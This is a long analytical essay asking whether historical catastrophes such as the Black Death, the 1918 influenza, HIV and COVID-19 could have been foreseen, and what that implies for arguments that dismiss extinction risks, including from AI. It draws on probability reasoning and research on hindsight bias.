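# Whether past catastrophes could have been predicted, and what that means for dismissing extinction risks

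## The dismissal and the reply from history

An extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Scientists can estimate some of these risks from records. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the research review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts the chance that one of that size strikes in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. There is no such record of engineered diseases or machines destroying civilisations, so people who fear these dangers have to argue from theory or analogy. Such risks are speculative, which describes the kind of evidence for them and leaves open whether they are real.

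In disputes about speculative risks, one person often thinks for ten minutes about how the danger could kill everyone, finds no plausible way, and concludes that there is no risk. Another replies that a thoughtful person just before the Black Death or the Second World War, which each killed tens of millions of people, would have reached the same conclusion the same way.

Both speakers have counterparts in print, mostly in the argument over artificial intelligence. In June 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in a newsletter, *Existential Risk?*, that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction, and promised to ask people who thought it could. By October he had done so, and he reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their scenarios were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". In December he told US senators, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng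 Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that he saw no plausible path to extinction. Ng took months to reach this conclusion, so the stock conversation, which lasts ten minutes, is a little unfair to the people who make the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that history is full of people minimising catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of the atomic bomb, which Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure would never go off. Nielsen thinks this was a reasonable belief for anyone who did not know the new physics, since the bomb amounts to bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry.

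### The two arguments, step by step

The dismissal runs as follows.

1. Someone searched for a plausible scenario: a described chain of events leading from the present to the death of every human.
2. The search ended without one.
3. If a real path to extinction existed, this search would have found a plausible scenario.
4. Therefore no real path exists, and the risk is zero.

The argument is valid, and the first two premises only report what happened, so its success depends on premise 3, which is a claim about how good the search was. A search's detection rate, *d*, is the chance that it would find a plausible scenario if a real path exists. A failed search reduces the chance that a real path exists to zero only if *d* is 100%. Ten minutes of an amateur's thought cannot reach that rate, and presumably neither can the much longer search by RAND Corporation researchers that Scientific American's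 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes.

Someone searching for paths to catastrophe can miss one by never thinking of it, or by thinking of it and wrongly setting it aside, as Leahy did with a bomb he had heard all about. The economics writer Noah Smith has documented a miss of the first kind in his own work. His *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) lists six ways in which humanity could die quickly, among them nuclear war, mass suicide and extermination by robots. Smith found no plausible way for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to cause any of them, though he left open that a more general AI might kill everyone. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he noticed that he had left out starvation, which could follow if the software that runs farm machinery failed and nobody could repair it. He writes that he "really should have thought of"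 this, because a famous story of 1909 has much the same plot. Nothing has happened to prove this route real, and Smith does not rank it among his chief worries, but he had missed it despite writing out a list and working through each item.

Nielsen gives reasons why even a long search for a detailed path to disaster might find nothing if the danger is a superhuman AI. Any path that people can already describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. People who do think of one may sensibly keep it to themselves. And a very convincing warning would probably change what people do, and so avert the disaster. These points are fair, but if no search could find the danger, then a failed search is not evidence against it, and belief in the danger has to rest on something else. Nielsen himself says that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument, and recalls that Szilard and Einstein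 took one to Roosevelt.

The reply from history has more steps.

1. Before the Black Death, and again before 1939, a thoughtful person could have searched in the same way.
2. That person would have found no plausible scenario.
3. The catastrophe came anyway.
4. So a search of this kind can fail although the danger is real.
5. Today's failed search is of the same kind.
6. Therefore today's failed search is no reason to think the risk small.

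Historians can check premise 2, and it may well be false for some of the favourite examples. If it is true, step 4 follows and refutes the dismissal in its absolute form, because a single miss shows that *d* is below 100%. The weak point is the move to step 6, from "can fail" to "tells us nothing". A pregnancy test sometimes misses a pregnancy, but a negative result is still informative. To reach step 6, the speaker would have to show that searches find nothing about as often when the danger is real as when it is not. Two famous disasters cannot show that, especially when the speaker picked them because they were disasters.

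Unpredictability does not favour either side. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or of the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow. The historical reply makes a similar point, but Cowen concludes from it that nobody should be much impressed by any forecast of extinction and that society should go ahead with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" cannot support "it will be fine". He is right, but it cannot support "it will be terrible" either.

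### Zero, lower, or not worth attention

People who dismiss a risk may mean that it is zero, that it is lower than they used to think, or that it does not deserve attention. These claims are easy to confuse, and Ng's Senate statement contains something close to each. He says he sees no plausible path to extinction but grants that he cannot prove AI harmless, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth will not bring hostile aliens, so he is not claiming that the risk is zero. He then multiplies three guesses, a 0.1% chance that an AI adopts a goal involving human extinction, a 1% chance that other systems fail to raise the alarm, and a 1% chance that an AI gains the means to kill everyone, to get 1 in 10 million per century. He offers the calculation as an illustration of method, while calling the risk "vanishingly small". Finally, he says that worry about extinction distracts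 lawmakers, who have limited time, from AI products that are doing harm now.

Each of these claims needs different support. A failed search can establish that a risk is zero only if the search was perfect, but a decent search can still lower the estimate. Whether the risk deserves attention also depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can do anything about it, and what else needs doing. People who think a house fire is very unlikely still buy insurance. Conversely, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but holds that more urgent harms should come first, a view that doesn't depend on a failed search. So the reply from history can at most refute the claim that the risk is zero, and refuting the other two would require numbers.

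### Misses and false alarms

The numbers have to include both how often searches missed real catastrophes and how often they turned up dangers that were not real. An everyday case shows why counting only the misses is not enough.

A tenant smells something faint and puts the chance of a fire in the building at 20%. This is her prior, the probability she holds before the next piece of evidence, which is that the smoke alarm is silent. Suppose the alarm stays silent in half of all real fires and never goes off without one. Out of 100 such evenings, 20 have a fire, and the alarm is silent on 10 of those and on all 80 harmless evenings. There is a fire on 10 of the 90 silent evenings, so her posterior, the probability after taking the silence into account, is about 11%. But if the alarm also goes off for toast and steam on half of the harmless evenings, it is silent on only 40 of them. There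 is then a fire on 10 of the 50 silent evenings, and her posterior is 20%, the same as her prior. The alarm misses half of all fires in both cases, so how much its silence should reassure her also depends on how often it gives false alarms.

A search for scenarios can also turn up a plausible-sounding scenario when no real path exists. Call the chance of this the false-find rate, *f*. There are reasons to expect *f* to be high for some searchers. Cowen remarks that destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together, so people who talk about the future for long enough tend to become gloomy. Ng borrows a related point from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people asked about the chance of a tsunami in California picture tsunamis and so give higher estimates. Demanding more detail before calling a scenario plausible, such as an engineering diagram, lowers *f* but makes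 the searcher more likely to miss a real danger.

Many past warnings of catastrophe were false alarms. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists the population bomb and peak oil, and Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) goes back to the 1930s, when British politicians expected the next war to wipe out civilisation. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) sets Malthus and the Y2K computer bug against the book's examples of ignored dangers, and adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. These examples don't disprove a new warning. Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately, and The Guardian's reviewer points out that one can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". But the false alarms do affect how much weight a scenario deserves merely because someone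 has proposed it.

### Base rates and reference classes

A prior like the tenant's 20% often starts from a base rate, which is how often events of a chosen class have happened in the past. Base rates can surprise people even when the arithmetic is simple. An article on disaster planning in The Conversation gives the example of a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of avoiding a flood every year is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood.

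The difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases with which to group a new one. A badly chosen class gives a precise but useless answer. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, in Project Syndicate's *Foreseeable Unforeseeables* (2020), describes how analysts pricing American mortgage securities in 2006 looked at recent American house prices, which had not fallen, and worked as if house prices never fell. They would have seen falls if they had included the United States in the 1930s or Japan in the 1990s.

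A speculative risk may have no obviously right reference class, and Alexander shows that two choices for AI give very different base rates. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But when a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, the older species died out every time by Alexander's (very rough) reading of prehistory, which gives a base rate of about 100%. He calls the trading of such counts "reference class tennis". The disasters in the historical reply are also a reference class, so one can ask why these cases were chosen and not others.

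### Black swans and unknown unknowns

People who make the historical reply often call their examples black swans. The term comes from the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb. His 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines a black swan as an event that is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards concoct explanations for, making it look predictable. Taleb had already connected this last habit with hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more foreseeable once one knows the outcome, in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004). The name recalls a story, reproduced in MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*, in which one black bird overturned a general rule supported by millions of sightings of white swans. Frankel adds that British philosophers still used the white swan as their example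 of a safe generalisation in the nineteenth century, long after travellers had found black swans in Australia. An event can therefore be a black swan to people who lack knowledge that others already have.

An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has thought of. A family packing for a holiday knows that someone may fall ill, though not who or when, so illness is a known danger. If it never occurs to them that the airline might go bankrupt, that is an unknown unknown, at least for them. Frankel argues that COVID-19, the American housing crash and the attacks of September 11, 2001 were all known kinds of danger, because informed analysts knew that such events could happen and were likely to happen eventually, even though they could not give the date or the details.

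The reply from history depends on cases where a sensible search would have missed the danger. If experts had already listed it, the case shows that a good search would have worked, which supports trusting such searches. The case may still count against trusting a layman's ten-minute search.

### Catastrophe and extinction

People survived all of the historical catastrophes, a fact the exchange tends to obscure. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the whole range of environments in which humans live, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and unfold faster than people could learn about it and respond. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. An event that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would leave 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. ÓhÉigeartaigh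 knows of no credible work that presents a plausible path to extinction through a natural pandemic alone.

This makes the Black Death an awkward example. Someone in 1340 who said that no disease could kill a third of Europe would have been badly wrong, but they would have been right to say that none could kill every human being. No failed search for a human extinction scenario has ever turned out to be mistaken, but this is limited comfort because nobody would have survived to notice the mistake. The reply from history therefore has to rely on evidence from smaller catastrophes and argue that searches for extinction scenarios are at least as likely to miss something.

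Anyone judging the exchange should first settle whether the two speakers disagree about extinction or catastrophe, and whether the claim is that the risk is zero, that it is lower than one thought, or that it does not deserve attention. The next step is to fix a standard for what counts as predictable, including whose knowledge matters and at what date, before looking at the cases. One can then go through the real catastrophes to see how many a search would have missed, and through the predicted catastrophes that never came. Comparing the current search with those earlier ones in time, expertise and range of scenarios gives a rough detection rate and false-find rate. Combining these rates with a prior from the least bad reference class available gives a posterior. The last step is to ask whether a risk of that size is worth acting on.

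## What counts as having been predictable

People who argue over whether a catastrophe was predictable often mean different things by the word. One person may mean that somebody had described such an event beforehand, and another that somebody had named the year. Both can be right about the same disaster, so a reader learns little from just being told it was "predictable" or "unpredictable". It is more useful to grade the event on five questions, using only what people wrote before it happened.

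1. Had anyone described this kind of event? The description has to be specific enough to exclude something. "A foreign bank will fail and take ours with it" qualifies, and "hard times are coming" does not.
2. Did anyone understand the mechanism, meaning the steps by which it would happen? Villagers below a volcano may know that it erupts without knowing anything about magma.
3. Did anyone give a probability? Many warnings contain only a phrase such as "sooner or later", which a grader should copy down as it stands instead of guessing what figure the writer had in mind.
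4. Did anyone foresee the scale? An engineer who expects a river to flood some cellars has not foreseen a flood that drowns the town.
5. Did anyone foresee the date, at least to within a decade or so?

The possible answers are "yes", "partly", "no" and "no record". "No record" matters for distant centuries, because someone may have predicted an event in a letter that has since been lost.

The date of a catastrophe hardly matters to the dispute about dismissing extinction risks, though it is what a government planning an evacuation most needs. Someone who dismisses a risk has looked for a scenario, and a scenario doesn't need a date. If people had described the kind of event, its mechanism and its approximate scale, a search could have found it even if everyone was wrong about the year. So the reply from history gets no support from people's ignorance of the date. It does get support if nobody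 imagined that the event could be so large, because the dispute is about whether a danger could grow large enough to kill everyone.

### Three searchers

Somebody, somewhere, has written down a great many possible disasters, and one obscure pamphlet does not show that an ordinary search would have worked. The grader therefore also has to ask who could have found the scenario, and can do so by imagining three searchers who live just before the event:

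- a layperson with an hour, who has a general education and whatever the newspapers and popular books of the day contain;
- a specialist with an hour, who also knows the technical literature of the field;
- a team with several months, whose members can consult other fields, do calculations and ask for unpublished data.

For each of them the grader judges whether the search would probably, possibly or probably not have turned up a plausible scenario. This is a matter of opinion, but it has to take account of where the scenario had already appeared. A layperson could have come across a danger that novelists and newspapers had written about. If the scenario had appeared only in a technical journal, the specialist would have had a fair chance of finding it and the layperson very little. If chemists knew half of the mechanism and meteorologists knew the other half, it might have taken the team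 to put them together.

A searcher may also find an idea and dismiss it, as Leahy did with the atomic bomb, so the grader should check how people at the time reacted to a warning. If most specialists who read it thought it absurd, an average specialist with an hour to spare would probably have thought so too, and the case counts as a miss for that searcher even though the warning was in print.

The grade for the layperson applies most directly to someone who has thought about a danger for ten minutes, while the grade for the team is relevant to the claim that experts have looked hard and found nothing.

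### Why only dated documents count

In the spring of 1974 an Oregon prison gave Carl Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence, an overnight pass, and he ran away. Bowles had been a model prisoner, but a local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now, shows that he could not be trusted". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes the case in *Hindsight* (1974) and points out that people read Bowles's good behaviour differently after he ran away than they would have if he had come back.

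Fischhoff tested this effect on students in Israel and published the results in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first of three experiments, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then gave a probability for each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. The Before group read only the passage. The four After groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each After group was told a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

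The Before group gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and the group who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff used four events (the others were a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy) and ran two of them twice, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who thought it had occurred. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled, as they do when a 25% chance becomes a 40% chance.

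The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight than the others to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp reverses. One student, who believed that the Gurkhas had won, justified her estimate by recalling that the Americans had beaten the British in the War of 1812. Anyone who searches an archive for warning signs after a disaster is open to the same influence.

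It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome. Someone who has drawn two red balls and two blue ones from an urn, and then draws another blue, should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher estimate before the draw. Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for this mistake. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. If they could have set the knowledge aside, their answers would have matched those of the Before group. Instead, they gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more on average than that group did, nearly as large an increase as among students who had received no such instruction. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher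 for it than those who did not. Someone who says today what a thoughtful European would have concluded in 1340 or 1938 faces a very similar task.

People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. They later asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). The effect was weak, at 57%, for events they believed had not happened. By the students' own later account, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place, but almost none of these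 misses remained in the forecasts they remembered making.

The grader counts only evidence from before the event, such as letters, reports and newspapers, and excludes later memoirs and interviews, even from honest witnesses. If a book went through several editions, the grader needs an edition published before the event.

### How well the experiments have held up

Other researchers have had mixed results with Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 participants and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. (Psychologists call this measure *d*, but it is unrelated to the detection rate.) If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical participant who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not. According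 to FORRT's online register of replications, the same team reproduced a related effect from a 1977 paper in another 608 people, at 0.40 standard deviations.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) reran the second experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled estimate was 0.12 standard deviations, which turns the 73% into about 55%. The register's entry on the 1975 paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication by Pinto (2024), making two failures against one success. That count may be too harsh, because the two failures may come from a single project. Both studies added a measure of depressive symptoms to the experiment, and their descriptions of the null result are almost identical.

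People may be better at setting aside their knowledge of an outcome than Fischhoff found. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants gave the true outcome an average probability of 60.7% in hindsight and 49.5% in foresight, a gap similar to the one Fischhoff found in 1975. But when participants who had first judged in hindsight were then asked for a foresight estimate, their average fell from 58.9% to 49.2%. They seem to have corrected for knowing the outcome by about the right amount.

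Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, asked 351 people presenting research posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. Their answers were unrelated to whether they had registered their predictions beforehand. Blank's team concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The result also suggests that a written forecast may do little to change how expected the outcome later seems to its author, though the forecast is still useful because other people can read it.

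Hindsight bias is probably real, though it appears less consistently than its fame suggests. The rule about dated documents would make sense even if the effect were tiny, since a reader can check a letter from 1913 but not an old man's memory of what he thought that year. It is also not enough for a grader to resolve to be careful. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time shows some promise.

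Fischhoff's 1974 monograph suggests practical ways to do this. An investigator should first ask whether anyone on the scene could have known, and only then who was to blame. Investigators can also write out how things might have gone otherwise and see how convincing the alternatives are. The best method, where possible, is to find judges who do not know the outcome. For the case of the escaped prisoner, he proposes disguising the details, sending them to other wardens and asking whether they would have issued the pass. This would be hard to do with the catastrophes in the historical reply, because most educated people would recognise the Black Death however it was disguised.

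### When officials say that nobody could have known

Some people have reason to make the opposite error and call a predictable event unforeseeable. An official who ignored a warning may do this even when the warning is on file. *Postdiction* describes how accusers and accused disagree about what was foreseeable in medical lawsuits and after large accidents. It attributes the disagreement to the accusers' hindsight, but the accused are also judging after the event, and they have more to lose.

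The evidence about this second error is thinner. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite a growing body of work on self-defence in hindsight, including a study of bad outcomes titled "I couldn't have seen it coming". They also distinguish between judging an event inevitable and judging it foreseeable, which people often confuse. A person can believe both that an event was bound to happen and that nobody could have seen it coming. This view can comfort those who were in charge, but people do not always hold it for that reason. *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say 'I Saw It Coming'*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by investigators who thought that calling a bad outcome inevitable might relieve people of blame. They found that the participants who did so had more symptoms of depression, which made helplessness seem a better explanation.

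Courts can wrongly blame people for failing to predict a disaster. In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced several scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) treats the verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias, in which the judges thought the defendants had known more than they did. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

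The five questions are useful here because each side tends to choose the one that suits it. The accuser finds someone who once described such an event and says it was foreseen, and the official replies that nobody gave the date. Both may be right, as they may be in the dispute over whether COVID-19 was a black swan. Answering each question separately usually leaves less to dispute. The remaining question is whether the warning reached the official, which matters for blame but not for whether a search could have found the danger.

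### Choosing the cases

Even careful grading of how predictable past catastrophes were will mislead if the cases are badly chosen. Someone who collects famous surprises will conclude that searches for risks nearly always fail, because people remember those events partly for having been surprises. Someone who collects warnings that proved right, such as those from an engineer whose managers ignored them, will conclude that people should act on every warning. Both collections omit the disasters that people foresaw and prevented, which leave little trace, and the many predicted disasters that never happened.

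Fischhoff and Beyth's study of the Nixon trips suggests a better way to judge what was predictable, although they designed it to test memory. Before each trip, they listed fifteen possible results, both likely and unlikely, chosen to cover most of what might happen. Afterwards, they checked whether each one had happened. A list like this includes the events that people expected and that happened, the surprises, the false alarms, and the events that nobody expected and that never happened.

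Nobody made such a list in 1340, so a historian has to approximate it with two samples. The rule is as follows.

1. Choose a kind of event, a minimum size and a period without considering whether anyone predicted the events, for instance every war since 1900 that killed more than a million people. Grade all of them, or draw lots if there are too many.
2. Choose a source of warnings without considering how they turned out, for instance every danger that a particular scientific academy raised over fifty years. Follow up all of them.
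3. Keep the two tallies apart. The first measures how often a search would have missed a real catastrophe, and the second how often a warning came to nothing.

The second tally is still not the false-find rate, *f*, because it leaves out cases in which people looked for a danger and correctly found none. These cases are the hardest to track down, since hardly anyone publishes them.

The catastrophes in the historical reply do not come from a sample of this kind. Grading them can establish whether a particular sort of search would have found a particular danger. But if the search would have missed four out of ten, it does not follow that such a search would find 60% of dangers in general.

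### An invented case

Suppose the flat roof of a covered market collapses under wet snow and kills 40 people. Afterward, the caretaker says he always knew it would fall, while the mayor says nobody could have foreseen it. A grader judging whether the collapse was predictable sets both claims aside at first and looks for what people wrote before it happened.

| Question | What people had written | Grade |
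|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | An engineering journal of January 1979 warned that 60 market halls with this design of roof could collapse | Yes |
| Mechanism | The same article explained how wet snow blocks the drains and overloads a beam | Yes |
| Probability | An insurer's report of 1980 gave each hall a 1 in 500 chance of collapse per year | Yes |
| Scale | The engineer and the insurer both assumed that halls would close in heavy snow, and expected only damage to stalls | No |
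| Date | Both expected a collapse in winter, but neither named a year | No |

The local newspaper and the public library had nothing on the subject. A layperson who spent an hour thinking about how 40 people might die in a market would probably have begun with fire or a stampede and might have thought of the roof, so the grade is "possibly". A structural engineer who read the journal would probably have found the scenario, and so would a team with several months. The team could also have discovered that this hall stayed open in all weathers, which was the fact missing from the estimate of scale.

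The mayor is right that nobody had foreseen the deaths, but wrong about the collapse. The caretaker may be telling the truth, but his claim does not affect the grade without a note from before 1987.

The case also shows that how good a warning looks depends on where one starts counting. Engineers seem to have a perfect record if one starts from the disaster, because there was one collapse and one good warning. Somebody who starts from the 1979 article finds that 59 of the 60 halls were still standing eight years later, and may consider the engineer an alarmist. But one collapse is about what the insurer's figure of 1 in 500 per hall per year would lead one to expect, since 60 halls over eight years make 480 hall-years, and 480 ÷ 500 is close to one. A single collapse is too little evidence to rule out a true risk several times higher.

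## Pandemics from the Black Death to COVID-19

People who make the reply from history usually start with the Black Death. The 1918 influenza, HIV and COVID-19 are also worth grading. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lists eleven major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, and these three killed by far the most people: about 50 million, 40 million and 22 million respectively. They could therefore have been picked by death toll alone, without knowing whether anyone had predicted them. The Black Death is included only because people keep citing it.

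### The Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and Paris in the late summer of 1348. According to *Medical Care or Disciplinary Discourses?*, it reduced Europe's population to less than half its former size, though other estimates put the death toll closer to a third. Suppose an educated European in 1340 had considered how so many people might die.

The Black Death had an old precedent in the Plague of Justinian, which killed millions of people in 541 and 542. *On societal response to pandemics* describes how the disease kept killing people until it disappeared around 750. Monasteries still had copies of Paul the Deacon's eighth-century history of the Lombards, which describes the villages that this plague emptied. Everyone with any schooling also knew about the pestilences in the Bible.

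Educated people could also have read about contagion. *Medical Jurisprudence*, an old review of writings on the subject, quotes the Roman historian Livy on the siege of Syracuse, where soldiers at first fell ill because of the season and the place, and later because they nursed and touched the sick. *The Black Death in Florence, Translated from the Italian of Boccacio*, Boling's translation, records that officials in Florence cleared the city of filth and turned sick people away, without success. Boccaccio wrote this afterwards, so it is poor evidence of what anybody had expected, but turning the sick away suggests that the officials suspected they carried something.

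Nobody in 1340 could have known that the bacterium *Yersinia pestis* causes plague or that fleas carry it. In 1348 the medical faculty of Paris blamed the plague on a meeting of three planets, which it said had corrupted the air. Anyone searching for future catastrophes in 1340 would therefore have got most of the mechanism wrong, and there is no record of anyone giving a probability or a date for the plague.

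Even so, a thoughtful person could probably have come up with a plausible scenario, contrary to the usual claim about this case. If asked how a third of Christendom might die, a cleric would probably have said "pestilence" within a minute. He would have found the scale harder to believe, since nothing like it had happened in Europe for six hundred years, but the chronicles contained an example.

### The influenza of 1918

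Anyone over forty in 1917 could remember an influenza pandemic. The one that began in 1889 killed about a million people worldwide and 132,000 in Britain, by Hallett's figures. A coronavirus may have caused it, but people at the time called it influenza. There had been earlier influenza pandemics too, and *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) used records going back to the 1700s to estimate how often bad ones occur.

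The kind of event was therefore familiar, and so was part of the mechanism. Doctors knew that influenza passed from person to person and travelled with ships and trains, but they did not know what caused it. Many bacteriologists blamed a bacterium, and nobody isolated the human influenza virus until 1933. This ignorance severely hampered attempts to make a vaccine, but it would hardly have hindered someone trying to imagine how a future pandemic might happen, who only had to suppose that the illness of 1889 might return in a worse form.

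The difficulty was predicting how much worse the 1918 influenza would be. Six of the pandemics in Fan and colleagues' records killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed at least 1.1%, about fourteen times the top of that range, and Hallett's figure of 50 million deaths would make it 2.7%. Britain lost 228,000 people, so a British doctor who expected a repeat of the earlier pandemic would have underestimated deaths by a factor of less than two at home and a factor of fifty worldwide. A well-read doctor might have corrected for this by considering India, where plague had killed some ten million people since 1896.

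### HIV

In June 1981, American doctors described five young men in Los Angeles with a kind of pneumonia that healthy people rarely get. HIV, the underlying cause, had already been spreading for decades, and geneticists have since traced it to west central Africa in the early twentieth century. By Hallett's count, it has infected 84 million people. Before there were drugs to treat it, HIV killed nearly everyone who caught it.

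People missed HIV for so long because someone who has it usually feels well for about ten years. If one person catches such a virus and infections double every year, about a thousand people are carrying it by the time the first patient falls ill, and about ten thousand by the time ten people are ill. Patients also die of diseases such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, which their weakened bodies can no longer resist, and in a country with few hospitals these look like ordinary deaths.

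Few specialists were looking for anything of the kind. In the 1972 edition of their textbook on infectious disease, the Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet and his co-author David White wrote that its future would most likely be very dull. They did allow that some wholly unexpected new disease might appear, but pointed out that nothing of the sort had happened in fifty years. (A more famous example of this optimism is worthless as evidence. Many books have the American surgeon general William Stewart declaring in the 1960s that it was time to close the book on infectious diseases, but researchers who looked for the remark could not find that he ever made it.)

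The parts of the mechanism behind AIDS had nevertheless been published by 1975. Doctors knew that syphilis could lie hidden for years, and specialists knew that apparently healthy people could pass on hepatitis B through blood and sex. In 1954 the Icelandic scientist Björn Sigurdsson had described "slow infections" in sheep, and a relative of HIV turned out to cause one of them. A specialist given an hour in 1975 would probably not have put these facts together, and a layperson would have had almost no chance. A team with several months might have done so if it included a vet, though I wouldn't call that likely.

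### The warnings before COVID-19

The record before COVID-19 is so much fuller that it is easiest to set out by date.

- **2003:** SARS, a new disease from a coronavirus, infected 8,096 people in several countries and killed 774.
- **2007:** Vincent Cheng and colleagues in Hong Kong wrote that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, were a "time bomb". Boyd (2021), in *Covid-19 was no black swan, but a paradigmatic black elephant*, recalls the warning.
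- **2008:** The British government published its first national risk register, which, as Strategic Risk reported, rated an influenza pandemic as the threat with the biggest impact.
- **2017:** Before the G20 summit in Germany, health ministers spent two days on an exercise in which a virus that caused coughing and choking escaped control in "Anycountry". *Leadership and decision-making under uncertainty* explains that this meant China.
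- **2018:** The World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. The name stands for a pathogen that nobody yet knows to cause human disease but that could start a pandemic. In a handbook of the same year, which *Evaluation of COVID-19 pandemic management in Türkiye* quotes, WHO predicted that the next pandemic would begin with a delay in recognising it.
- **September 2019:** The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a body that WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned in *A World at Risk* of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It concluded, as *Seeing beyond COVID-19* puts it, that the world was "comprehensively unprepared".
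- **18 October 2019:** At an exercise in New York called Event 201, leaders from business and public bodies worked through an imaginary coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people.

None of these people knew that a pandemic was about to start. The organisers of Event 201 chose a coronavirus because SARS had made it an obvious candidate, and the timing of the exercise was a coincidence. Experts had been saying for years that a pandemic would eventually come, according to *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, but nobody had said when it would start.

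### The odds that officials gave

Some of the warnings included numbers, and the most useful of these are in two confidential British risk assessments that the Covid inquiry has released. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024) is dated by its release, but its latest figures are from December 2017. There had been four influenza pandemics in a hundred years, so it gives the chance of another as 3–4% a year. One of the four had been very severe, so it gives the chance of a very severe one as 1–2%.

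Its companion, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), covers diseases other than influenza. Its reasonable worst case was an outbreak of a new respiratory coronavirus, which might start abroad and reach Britain before anyone had identified it. This was a remarkably good description of what happened about two years later, but the estimated death toll was only 200.

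| What the assessors imagined | Chance per year | British deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate influenza pandemic, as in 1957 or 1968 | 2% | 65,600 |
| Severe influenza pandemic, as in 1918 | 1–2% | 820,000 |
| New infectious disease, such as a coronavirus | 0.5–5% | 200 |

By June 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, over a thousand times as many as the assessment of new diseases allowed for, but comfortably between the two estimates for influenza. The department had anticipated both this kind of disease and a death toll of this size, but in separate assessments.

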